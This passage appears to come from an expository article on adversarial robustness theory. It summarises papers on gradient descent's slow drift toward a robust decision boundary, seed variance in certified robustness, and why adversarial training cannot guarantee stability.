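Training can also move towards a robust boundary, but very slowly. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran, 2026) studies a network with two neurons and two training points, at −1 and 1, where the most robust boundary is at 0. After the network has classified both points correctly, gradient descent moves the boundary towards 0, but for almost every starting point the remaining distance shrinks only like 1/log(T), where T is the number of steps. Halving this distance means squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million, and the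 error count is zero throughout. The result concerns the last part of the approach to the best margin, and a network can have a useful margin long before then.

*On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports that certified robustness differs greatly between networks trained with different random seeds, and that robustness on one set of data carries over unevenly to test sets.

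### What adversarial training adds

In the cube example, adversarial training would immediately distinguish the two networks, because f fails under the worst small perturbation at every corner and g does not. Bastounis and colleagues accept that it could overcome f's instability, but warn that checking every point in a ball around each input can be overwhelming when n is large.

An earlier paper, *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI* (Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić, 2021), constructs problems where, given enough data points, every accurate network of a given size is unstable at some of them. Adversarial training therefore cannot make a network of that size stable without losing accuracy. A stable and accurate network exists, but its size has to depend on the data. The theorem also guarantees its stability only within a tiny radius, which shrinks with the fourth power of the number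 of points. The 2023 construction avoids both limitations because g has the same architecture as f and the radius t is fixed.

According to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025), networks cannot learn robustness from data alone, because robustness is a property of inputs outside the data set. Adversarial training supplies some of those inputs, but only near the training points. If the supplied inputs include none of the k displaced corners, g can pass adversarial training with its boundary unchanged.
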